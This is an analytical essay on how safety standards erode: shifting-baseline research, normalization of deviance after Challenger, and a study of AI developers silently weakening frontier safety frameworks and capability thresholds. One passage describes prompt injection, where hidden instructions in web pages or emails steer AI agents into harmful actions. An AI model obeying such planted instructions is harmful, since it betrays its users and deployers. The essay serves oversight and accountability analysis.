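The minimum safety standard should be defined by the harm that gets past safeguards, because a more capable model, such as Astra, can be riskier even when its safeguards are better.

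## How people lose track of an earlier standard

A company can write a fixed minimum and still drift away from it, because people have to decide which cases count as harmful. Their idea of harm can change while the wording stays the same. Most research on such changes comes from outside AI.

### Fishers who never saw the big fish

Pauly described shifting baseline syndrome in 1995 without testing it. Ten years later, researchers surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish stocks had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named about five times as many once-plentiful species that were now depleted as young fishers did, and about four times as many depleted fishing spots. Some old fishers had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers knew that large fish had ever been common.

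Some of that gap would exist even if the sea had never changed. Someone who has fished for forty years has had more time to see a site decline than someone who has fished for five, and has more days from which to pick the best. The researchers also had no record of what the old fishers believed when they were young.

A result from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil is harder to explain that way. According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older fishers who used beach nets said that people had overfished a certain shark, while beginners wrongly thought it was naturally rare. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* also found that older fishers there tended to report a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones did.

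Papworth and colleagues argued in 2009 that researchers need two kinds of evidence before they can diagnose shifting baseline syndrome from a difference between old and young. They must show that the environment changed and that people's accounts of the change fit the biological records. Otherwise the old may just be nostalgic. If both conditions hold and the generations still differ, the young may never have learned what the old knew (*generational amnesia*). If people wrongly believe that the past was like the present, they may have forgotten their own experience (*personal amnesia*). One of the researchers warned in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) that time can warp memories and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring as a baseline.

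The syndrome does not appear everywhere. In Barcelona, fishers' accounts of six commercial species did not differ significantly from the scientific stock assessments. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, found new evidence of the syndrome but still described the overall evidence as scarce.

In AI, a generation can be very short. A programmer who joins a company in 2026 may never have worked in a place where people read every code change.

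### Five years to get used to the cold

People can also adjust within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) examined 2.18 billion tweets that people in the continental United States sent between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets about weather in each county and week, and compared that week's temperature with the local average for the same time of year in 1981–1990. Some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since then, so they could see how people's reactions depended on what they had recently experienced.

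People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season. But after about five years of the same unusual cold, they no longer tweeted more about it. Moore and colleagues estimate that people compare the weather with that of two to eight years earlier, and that the weather two to four years earlier matters most.

To test whether people had learned to cope with the cold, the researchers measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those tweets more negative, even after five to ten years, so the weather was still bothering people even though they had stopped remarking on it.

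The study relied on Twitter users, who are not a fair sample of Americans, and the researchers followed counties rather than individuals. The results for heat are less precise than those for cold and cover only humid conditions. People may find storms and floods harder to get used to than a change in average temperature.

A reference that follows a few years behind can hide a trend. Suppose a place warms by 0.05°C a year, and people compare each year with the weather four years earlier. Each year will seem 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after eighty years, when the place has warmed by 4°C. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to simulations of a century with high emissions, the average year seemed only slightly warm, and 26% of years seemed cooler than normal.

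The same arithmetic applies to AI errors. If an agent's error rate rises by half a percentage point a year, a reviewer who remembers only the last four years will always think the rate is 2 points above normal.

### When blue dots become rare

Standards can also tighten. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For about half the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

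In further experiments, students did the same when the researchers told them that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or offered $10 to each of the five most consistent students. They also did this when judging whether faces looked threatening.

In the experiment closest to safety work, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

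The effect also works in reverse. When blue dots rose from 6% to 50% of the total, students stopped calling some of the in-between dots blue. The weather tweets fit this pattern, because people remarked less on unusual cold as it became more common.

An organisation whose standards tighten may fail to notice its own success. If harmful code changes fall from 5% to 1% of all changes, but reviewers begin to flag clumsy, harmless ones too, the share they flag may stay at 5%.

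Other experiments seem to contradict this. When people search simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives, they miss a far larger share of them if only 2% of bags contain one than if half do. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that the results differed depending on whether people found out when they were wrong. They analysed the answers of 51 people who each judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% partway through.

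People who got no feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as the Harvard students had, while those who got feedback after every answer called fewer of them blue. A second experiment, in which people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave much the same result. But people who started with feedback kept applying the narrower definition after the feedback stopped.

Feedback could have this effect when harmful changes become rare. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half of 1,000 changes are harmful, the reviewer misses 100 and wrongly flags 25. If only 1% are harmful, the reviewer misses 2 and wrongly flags about 50. If the reviewer is told about every mistake, almost all of the feedback in the second case is about false alarms, and the obvious way to make fewer mistakes is to flag less.

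Feedback at work is usually more lopsided than in the experiment. A programmer complains at once when a reviewer wrongly blocks a change, but people may not notice for months that a harmful change got through. Reviewers at a real company are therefore probably under more pressure to approve changes.

| What happens | How the standard tends to move | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases become more common | It loosens | Dots, weather |
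| Bad cases become rarer, and people get no feedback | It tightens | Dots, faces, research proposals |
| Bad cases become rarer, and people learn of every mistake | It loosens | Dots, shapes |
| Conditions get worse, and newcomers replace people who remember | It loosens | Fishers in Mexico and Brazil |

The middle two rows come from short experiments in which a wrong answer harmed nobody, so they do not show how long such changes would last among professional reviewers.

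### When nothing has gone wrong yet

People can also relax a standard because breaking it has had no bad consequences. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. When it did damage some seals on early shuttle flights, engineers studied the damage, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. They then treated similar damage on later flights as expected. In 1986, a seal failed when *Challenger* launched on an unusually cold morning, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

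In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed they were being careful. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. Only someone who checked the last decision against the original design would have seen how far they had moved from it.

The shuttle's 24 earlier missions were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 38% (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38).

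*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) summarises security researcher Johann Rehberger's argument that companies are treating AI agents in the same way. A language model does not reliably follow instructions, especially if an attacker has hidden other instructions in a web page or email that it reads (*prompt injection*). Companies nevertheless let agents take important actions based on the model's output. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies gradually relax their precautions or stop having people check. Rehberger concludes that they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

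Rehberger's argument is an analogy, and it would be stronger with figures on how much checking companies did before and after. Checking less after good experience is also often sensible. If an agent makes 3,000 changes to files and careful checks find no harmful mistake, its true rate of such mistakes is probably below one in a thousand. That gives the company a reason to check less, provided that the next 3,000 tasks are similar.

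But that reasoning does not work for attacks, because an attacker chooses when to strike and may wait until the agent has access to something worth stealing. A year without an attack may only mean that nobody tried, so a company needs to test the agent with staged attacks before it relaxes its precautions.

The analogy with *Challenger* is also imperfect, because NASA could have judged the damaged seals against a written design, while AI companies may have no comparable standard.

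### The widening meaning of AI safety

The meaning of "safety" in AI has broadened. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from a common definition in safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that AI safety has expanded to include new kinds of harm, such as discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction, as well as milder harm, such as a chatbot leaving its users anxious or dependent on it.

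The evidence is a selection of government papers, research articles and statements by organisations. It shows that people use the word in these ways, but not how common each use is or when it became common.

The result also depends on the baseline. Fearnley and Habli compare AI safety with an older engineering field, so part of what they call a change over time may be a difference between two groups of people. Many who wrote about AI safety in the early 2010s were already worried about superintelligent machines. If their usage is the baseline, the term has since expanded to cover discrimination and emotional wellbeing, but it already covered human extinction.

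The meaning of "AI safety" has narrowed as well as widened. Fearnley and Habli cite the UK's AI Safety Institute, which listed biased outputs among its concerns. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias.

Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. It helps people notice harms that engineers used to overlook, and it encourages developers to state exactly which harms their safety arguments cover. But it can also overload the field and divide the people in it. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

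A company can add to the list of harms it tries to prevent while becoming more tolerant of those already on it, so a widening concept of safety is compatible with Rehberger's argument.

An average score can hide a decline from an earlier standard. Suppose a company tests its model on two serious dangers in 2026, and the model handles 95% of the cases safely in each. By 2028, the company has added eight milder problems, on which the model scores 99%, while its scores on the two serious dangers have fallen to 85%. The average has risen from 95% to 96.2%. The company can keep the decline visible by reporting the original two scores separately.

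### The missing study of AI users

No published study seems to have tracked the same people's tolerance of AI errors or risks over time. Repeated opinion polls can't substitute for such a study, because the technology changes between polls. If more people accept an AI system's medical advice in 2026 than in 2024, they may have become less demanding, or the advice may have improved.

A study that could settle the question would keep the AI's work the same and watch the people:

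1. Save several hundred pieces of AI work from 2026, some of them faulty, and divide them into sets of equal difficulty.
2. Recruit several hundred people who review AI work in their jobs. Every three months for two or three years, give each of them a set they haven't seen, and ask which pieces they would accept and what is wrong with the others.
3. Choose some of the reviewers at random to learn which of their answers were wrong, and others to reread the original standard with examples before each round.
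4. Add newcomers to the profession in every round and give them the same sets.
5. Ask everyone how often AI systems made such mistakes in 2026, and compare their answers with the records.

The work would all date from 2026, so better models could not explain a change in what people accept. If the original reviewers accepted more faulty work each year, their own standards would have loosened, but if only the newcomers accepted more, the cause would be closer to generational amnesia. The researchers would also have to keep testing people who leave their reviewing jobs, since the strictest reviewers might quit first.

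Researchers could run a smaller experiment sooner. They could repeat the ethics-board experiment with AI-written code or medical advice, make the faulty examples rarer, and tell some participants only about their false alarms. This would show which way participants' standards move over an afternoon, but not whether the change lasts.

### Signs that a standard has slipped

An organisation can test its reviewers with old cases. Suppose a company keeps 200 code changes that its reviewers rejected in 2026 and 200 that they approved. In 2028, it mixes all 400 and gives them to its current reviewers without the old verdicts. The reviewers approve 30 of the changes that their predecessors rejected.

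That number alone is weak evidence that the standard has changed, because reviewers are never fully consistent about borderline cases. If the current reviewers also reject about 30 of the changes that their predecessors approved, the two groups probably apply the same standard with some random variation. If they reject only 5 of those, the standard has probably loosened. If they reject 30 that their predecessors approved but approve only 5 that their predecessors rejected, it has probably tightened.

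The company should also ask the reviewers to describe any fault they see in a change they approve. A reviewer who sees the fault and approves the change anyway has a looser standard, while one who doesn't see it may have lost skill or attention. The reviewers may also have a good reason for the new verdict, such as a later safeguard that makes an old fault harmless, but they should be able to say what it is.

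Several other signs are cheaper to look for:

- Staff report fewer problems, but the company spends as much as before on repairs and refunds. They may have stopped remarking on the problems, as people did with the weather.
- Managers granted three exceptions to a rule in its first year and forty last year, and new staff think the exception is the rule.
- People defend a shortcut by saying that it has always worked, and cannot name a test that it might have failed.
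- Staff believe that agents have always made a certain mistake, but the old logs contain hardly any examples.
- Reviewers flag as many cases as ever, although tests with a fixed scoring rule show that serious faults have become rare. Here the standard has probably tightened, and the company may be overlooking a real improvement.

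## Changing a safety target and recording the change

Old test cases can show that reviewers apply a rule more loosely than they used to. When a company rewrites the rule, anyone can find the change by comparing the two versions, but most readers rely on the company's own account of what it changed.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined changes to developers' safety frameworks and how much the developers' published accounts of those changes leave out. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where a company published an account of its revision, the account did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes.

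### Counting the changes

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The study covers 710 commitments, defined as statements in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so "we may consult experts" counts as well as "we will".

A change is *material* if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

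For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The table gives an example of each answer.

| Old commitment | New commitment | The company's account | Zhu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta will not release a high-risk model | Meta may release it once safeguards have reduced the risk | States this change | Announced |
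| Microsoft discusses improvements to its framework every six months | At least every twelve months | Mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI will continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing | OpenAI may use outside evaluators at its discretion | Does not mention it | Silent |

The eight revisions that came with an account of the changes contain 392 material changes. The companies announced 140 of these, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The share of silent changes is 64% if partly announced changes count as silent, and 30% if they don't. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so neither percentage includes its 88 material changes.

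The 75% is the share of weakening changes in a different set, the 306 material changes to existing commitments in all twelve pairs. Zhu counted 173 new commitments separately. If each counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 48%. Neither percentage is weighted by importance, so a dropped promise to pause development counts the same as a dropped meeting.

Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So the accounts mention the subject of a commitment about as often whether it was weakened or strengthened, but they are less likely to make the change clear when it was a weakening.

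Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. By the strict reading, the company's account identified eight of the ten it strengthened and none of the six it weakened. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), describes two main changes, earlier tracking of some risks and higher security against misuse, both of which tighten the framework.

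Longer accounts were not much better at identifying changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy was more than 14,000 words long but did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Microsoft's 291-word account missed 18 of 21.

### How far to trust the count

No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. A Claude model coded them first, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of the rest. Further runs of the same model disagreed with many of the codes, so Zhu re-examined 249 rows. That lowered the strict figure only from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient figure from 53% to 30%. I therefore trust the 64% much more than the 30%.

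Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which way commitments had moved, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. Because they used Zhu's rulebook, their agreement shows that the rules are clear but not that they are right. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the seven companies.

The figures also depend on the size of the unit counted. The strict figure falls to 49% if a whole section of a framework counts as announced when the company announced any change in it.

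Some of Zhu's verdicts are debatable. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy replaced the original promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until a model had the stronger safeguards it needed. Zhu calls this a silent weakening, and Anthropic did write in the changelog that it was *maintaining* its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could reply that the interim measures had to give the same level of assurance, and that version 2.2 still required it to pause training in some cases.

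### Correction or erosion?

Loosening a safety commitment is a correction if the company has learned that the old one was stricter than the danger warranted, and erosion if the danger is the same and the company merely found the commitment inconvenient. Only some of the examples in Anthropic's record are easy to classify.

In 2024, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, only further testing. It reasoned that this ability, at the level first considered, was not dangerous enough to require those safeguards. If that is true, the change corrected the original rule.

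In the same revision, Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods. On its page of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) also discloses that its latest evaluations had been three days late. Three days is a short delay and the reason for the change is plausible, although extending a deadline just after missing it looks bad. One could check the reason by seeing whether the evaluations improved under the six-month interval.

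In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stronger security standard, Anthropic decided that the standard need not withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. It argued that misuse for biological weapons would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a trick for getting past the safeguards would achieve this more easily than theft. The argument may well be right, but the timing is more awkward than in the previous case, because a company has the strongest incentive to find such an argument when a standard is about to take effect.

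Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, is the hardest case. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for restructuring its commitments:

- The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended.
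- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the higher levels required. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls the highest security level "currently not possible" and expects it to need help from the national security community.

Anthropic adds that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also credits the old policy with results, including better software for blocking dangerous requests.

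None of the three reasons for version 3.0 is that the danger is smaller than Anthropic thought in 2023, so the change doesn't correct an estimate of risk. One reason is ambiguity about a threshold, which Anthropic had previously treated as a reason to apply the stricter safeguards. The other two concern what a single company can achieve. The case for version 3.0 therefore has to be that keeping the old promise would not have made the world safer, which depends on the argument about careless competitors.

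People who follow Anthropic closely disagree about the revision. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), says the revision abandons many commitments, including one not to move ahead if that would be dangerous. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

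Karnofsky is right that the text allowed revisions, but that doesn't justify any particular revision. It mainly shows that the old promise protected people less than many of them thought.

Anthropic did keep a strict standard to measure from. Its risk reports must describe the gap between the company's current measures and its recommendations for the whole industry. People use 280 ppm of carbon dioxide as a baseline in a similar way, without proposing to return to it. However, Anthropic expects the recommendations to "evolve significantly". If the gap narrows, readers will need to know whether the safeguards improved or the recommendations became easier to meet. Anthropic could show which by also reporting the gap between its current measures and the February 2026 recommendations.

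In the policy, Anthropic says it will try not to make the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Lowering goals for that reason is a good working definition of erosion, and loosening a commitment because one company can't meet it alone comes uncomfortably close to that.

Zhu's 75% may reflect erosion across the industry, but it doesn't prove it. If the first drafts had been too strict about as often as too lenient, roughly half of the corrections should have tightened them. But people who know little about a danger may sensibly start out strict and relax as they learn, as the planetary boundaries researchers did with their first guess at a nitrogen limit. AI companies can give the same explanation if they can say what they learned.

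### A doubling of what?

Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In the February 2025 version, a model met this threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development so that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025, the company changed the second phrase to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Zhu reports that the announcement described such threshold definitions as "sharpened".

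Suppose AI progress, measured in an invented unit, ran at 1.0 a year from 2020 to 2024 and at 1.8 a year in 2025 and 2026. "Historical rates" could then mean several things.

| Period used as the baseline | Average rate | A doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2020–2026 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 2025–2026 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The middle row is a seven-year average, (5 × 1.0 + 2 × 1.8) ÷ 7, or about 1.23. If progress runs at 2.2 a year in 2027, that is more than double the rate in the fixed period but less than double the average. The new wording could also be applied more strictly, since somebody could read "historical" as including slower decades before 2020, or treat a 50% rise as substantial. Whoever applies the threshold can now choose both the baseline and how large a rise counts.

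Losing the dates matters more over a longer time. Suppose the rate rises by 15% every year after 2024. In 2029 it will be double the 2020–2024 rate. It will not be double the average of all earlier years since 2020 until 2032, when it will be three times the 2020–2024 rate. It will never be more than about 31% above the average of the previous three years.

DeepMind also dropped the words "can or". The old threshold covered a model that could accelerate research this much, but the new one covers only a model that people have already used to do so. I think this change is at least as large as removing the dates, because a threshold that is met only after the acceleration has happened gives little warning of it.

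DeepMind could fairly say that "2x" was only an example and that nobody has a settled measure of how fast AI progressed in 2020. In the announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said that the framework would keep evolving with new research and lessons from its use. That is a good reason to improve the measure, but not to leave out the period.

Anterola and colleagues show one way to keep both a number and a reference period in a target. As a minimum threshold that any company could accept, they propose a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They insist on fitting the trend to a fixed period, for the reason the 15% example illustrates.

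Their worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored 161, up from Claude Opus 4.5's 145 a little over four months earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times the baseline rate, below the threshold.

Mythos would have passed a test that asked only for a doubling, but it might not have met DeepMind's old threshold, since the index doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues chose fivefold because they wanted the least demanding of the companies' own rules. They could count it as compatible with DeepMind's threshold because DeepMind no longer gives even an example of what "substantially" means.

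A fixed period has weaknesses too. The index needs new benchmarks as models master the old ones, and each addition may affect the measured trend. The proposed rule also detects only acceleration that happened before the new model could contribute to it.

Anthropic has rewritten its version of this threshold more than once. In February 2026, the threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic replaced the dates with a comparison to the rate of progress it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. Anthropic said on its public page that this did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

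In July, Anthropic added the condition that progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate it has observed without much help from AI. Suppose that the fastest such rate was 1.0 a year, that progress without AI would by now have slowed to 0.5, and that actual progress is 1.1. This could cross the threshold under the April wording, because 1.1 is more than double 0.5, but not under the July wording, which also requires progress of at least 2.0.

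The July change makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic explains why with almost exactly this case. The threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway acceleration, not steady progress, even if AI does much of the work. This is a respectable argument that the old wording didn't serve its purpose. But a company whose research would slow by half without its own models has a different problem with how well people can still check the work, and that problem deserves its own threshold.

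### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now cover revisions to developers' safety frameworks. According to Zhu, California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within thirty days. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. For each update, they must write a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

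Neither set of rules requires the company to list each change. A sentence such as Microsoft's, about adjusting the update cadence "to align with regulatory obligations", describes how and why the practice changed without revealing that reviews may now be half as frequent. The reason is also odd, because reviews every six months already satisfied a rule that requires one at least every twelve months. Microsoft seems to have relaxed a stricter voluntary practice to match the legal minimum.

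SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The strict silent rate was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, but there is no sign yet that it has helped.

### Tests that nobody updates

A safety test can also fail because it stays the same while the models and their users change. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, researchers interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. One regularly updated a benchmark and estimated an expiry date for each set of questions. The other four had not changed their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to.

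Their reasons were mostly practical. One had meant to maintain a benchmark but lost the incentive because they never found out whether anyone used it. Another could not easily get the new data needed for an update. Five people drawn mostly from the researchers' own networks can't represent the field, but these obstacles are probably common.

Three of the five said that people often stop using a test once all the models do very well on it. One also warned that models learn published questions during training. Suppose a model answers 70% of new questions safely and 100% of those it saw in training. If 40% of a test has leaked into its training data, the model will score 82% (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100). A chart would show a 12-point improvement although the model is no safer. New dangers also emerge after a test is written. One developer mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss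 drugs such as Ozempic, which an older test would probably miss.

According to the interviews, companies constantly change their internal safety evaluations as staff learn from users and from staged attacks. This keeps the tests relevant, but companies rarely publish them, so an outsider who hears that a score has gone up can't tell whether the model improved or the test got easier.

A company can avoid both problems by keeping some old questions secret, adding new ones each year and reporting the two scores separately. The secret questions show change over time, and the new ones show how the model performs in current use. But outsiders can't inspect the secret questions, so someone they trust has to hold them. The paper also calls for shared rules on when to update or retire a benchmark. Benchmarks have nothing comparable to the version numbers and out-of-date notices that software developers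 use.

### A procedure for changing a target

A company or regulator that wants to change a safety target could proceed in five steps:

1. Say whether the reason is a better measurement, a change in the world, or a change in values or cost.
2. Apply the old and new versions to the same cases.
3. List every change with its direction.
4. Keep the old version public.
5. Say who approved the change.

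Different reasons for changing a safety target call for different evidence. A company that claims a better measurement should show what it can now measure and apply the correction to its earlier models as well. A company that says the world has changed should give evidence of the change. If the safeguards cost more than the company is willing to pay, no measurement will settle whether that is acceptable, and people outside the company can argue about the cost.

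This step is weak because companies will prefer to cite a measurement as the reason for a change when the real reason is cost. Real revisions also have several reasons at once, as version 3.0 did. A company can make its reason easier to check by stating what would prove it wrong. In 2024, for example, Anthropic could have said that it would return to quarterly evaluations if the six-monthly ones turned out no more thorough.

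Applying the old and new targets to the same cases can show whether a change made the target stricter or looser, even when the wording doesn't. Comparing the two readings of DeepMind's threshold at a rate of 2.2 a year did this. When the target has a measured score, this comparison is the bridge test, and it also needs a cap on the total loss.

Many commitments have no score, though, and past models may have been so far below a threshold that both versions of a commitment lead to the same result. The useful cases are close to the threshold, so someone has to invent them. A company may choose cases that make the new version look good, but an outside reviewer could add a few. Anthropic's July changelog shows that one well-chosen case can explain a change better than a page of general description.

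Zhu proposes a legal duty to list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. A *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked, provides part of this information with little effort. Zhu traced one revision that Anthropic had redlined, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, including two that the written summaries did not clearly identify. But Anthropic published nothing that gave the direction of those two, and six of the fifteen marked passages were only editorial.

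A full list can hide an important change among dozens of small ones, and the direction of a change is sometimes a matter of opinion, since 54 of the changes Zhu traced moved in both directions. The company could list the changes it considers most important first and mark the mixed ones as mixed. This amount of work is manageable, since the 14,000 words Anthropic wrote on version 3.0 would have allowed more than 160 words for each of its 86 changes.

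One entry, for an invented company that makes a change like DeepMind's, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old wording | AI progress is double its 2020–2024 rate |
| New wording | AI progress is double its average rate since 2020 |
| Reason | Changed world: progress has run at 1.8 a year for two years without serious harm |
| Same case | At 2.2 a year, the old threshold is crossed and the new one is not |
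| Direction | Looser, for as long as progress keeps speeding up |
| Approved by | The board, on a stated date |

Writing the reason down makes it easier to question. Here the company is relaxing a limit because nothing has gone wrong yet, and a reader who knows about the *Challenger* disaster would want better evidence.

Readers need the earlier text to check a list of changes. Anthropic keeps all the old versions of its scaling policy online, but it has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers can't verify that document's changelog. A company can also replace a document without changing its version number, as Meta did with its framework in March 2025. The new copy had a narrower scope and no longer covered models that only match the most advanced ones.

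Readers may mistake an old policy for the current one, but a clear notice on the first page should mostly prevent that. Security details are a better reason to withhold text, and the company can black out those passages and file the full version with a regulator. Old test questions need to be handled differently from old policies, because publishing them would spoil them for future tests.

Naming the people who approved a change gives others someone to question. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. That is clearer than an unsigned update, but everyone involved has a connection to the company. An outside body would be more independent but slower, and would probably know less about the models.

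A reasonable compromise is to let a company tighten a target immediately, but require it to publish a proposal and wait for comments before loosening one. A looser target should also not apply to a model the company is already assessing, just as French engineers freeze the standards for a new tram early in the project. This would have kept Anthropic's looser rule on insiders from taking effect in the same month the security standard first applied.

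The serious objection is that companies will promise less to begin with if loosening a commitment is slow and embarrassing. A company could limit this problem by giving a strict commitment an end date. For example, it could bind for two years and then lapse unless the board renews it. The company should record a lapse as a loosening too.
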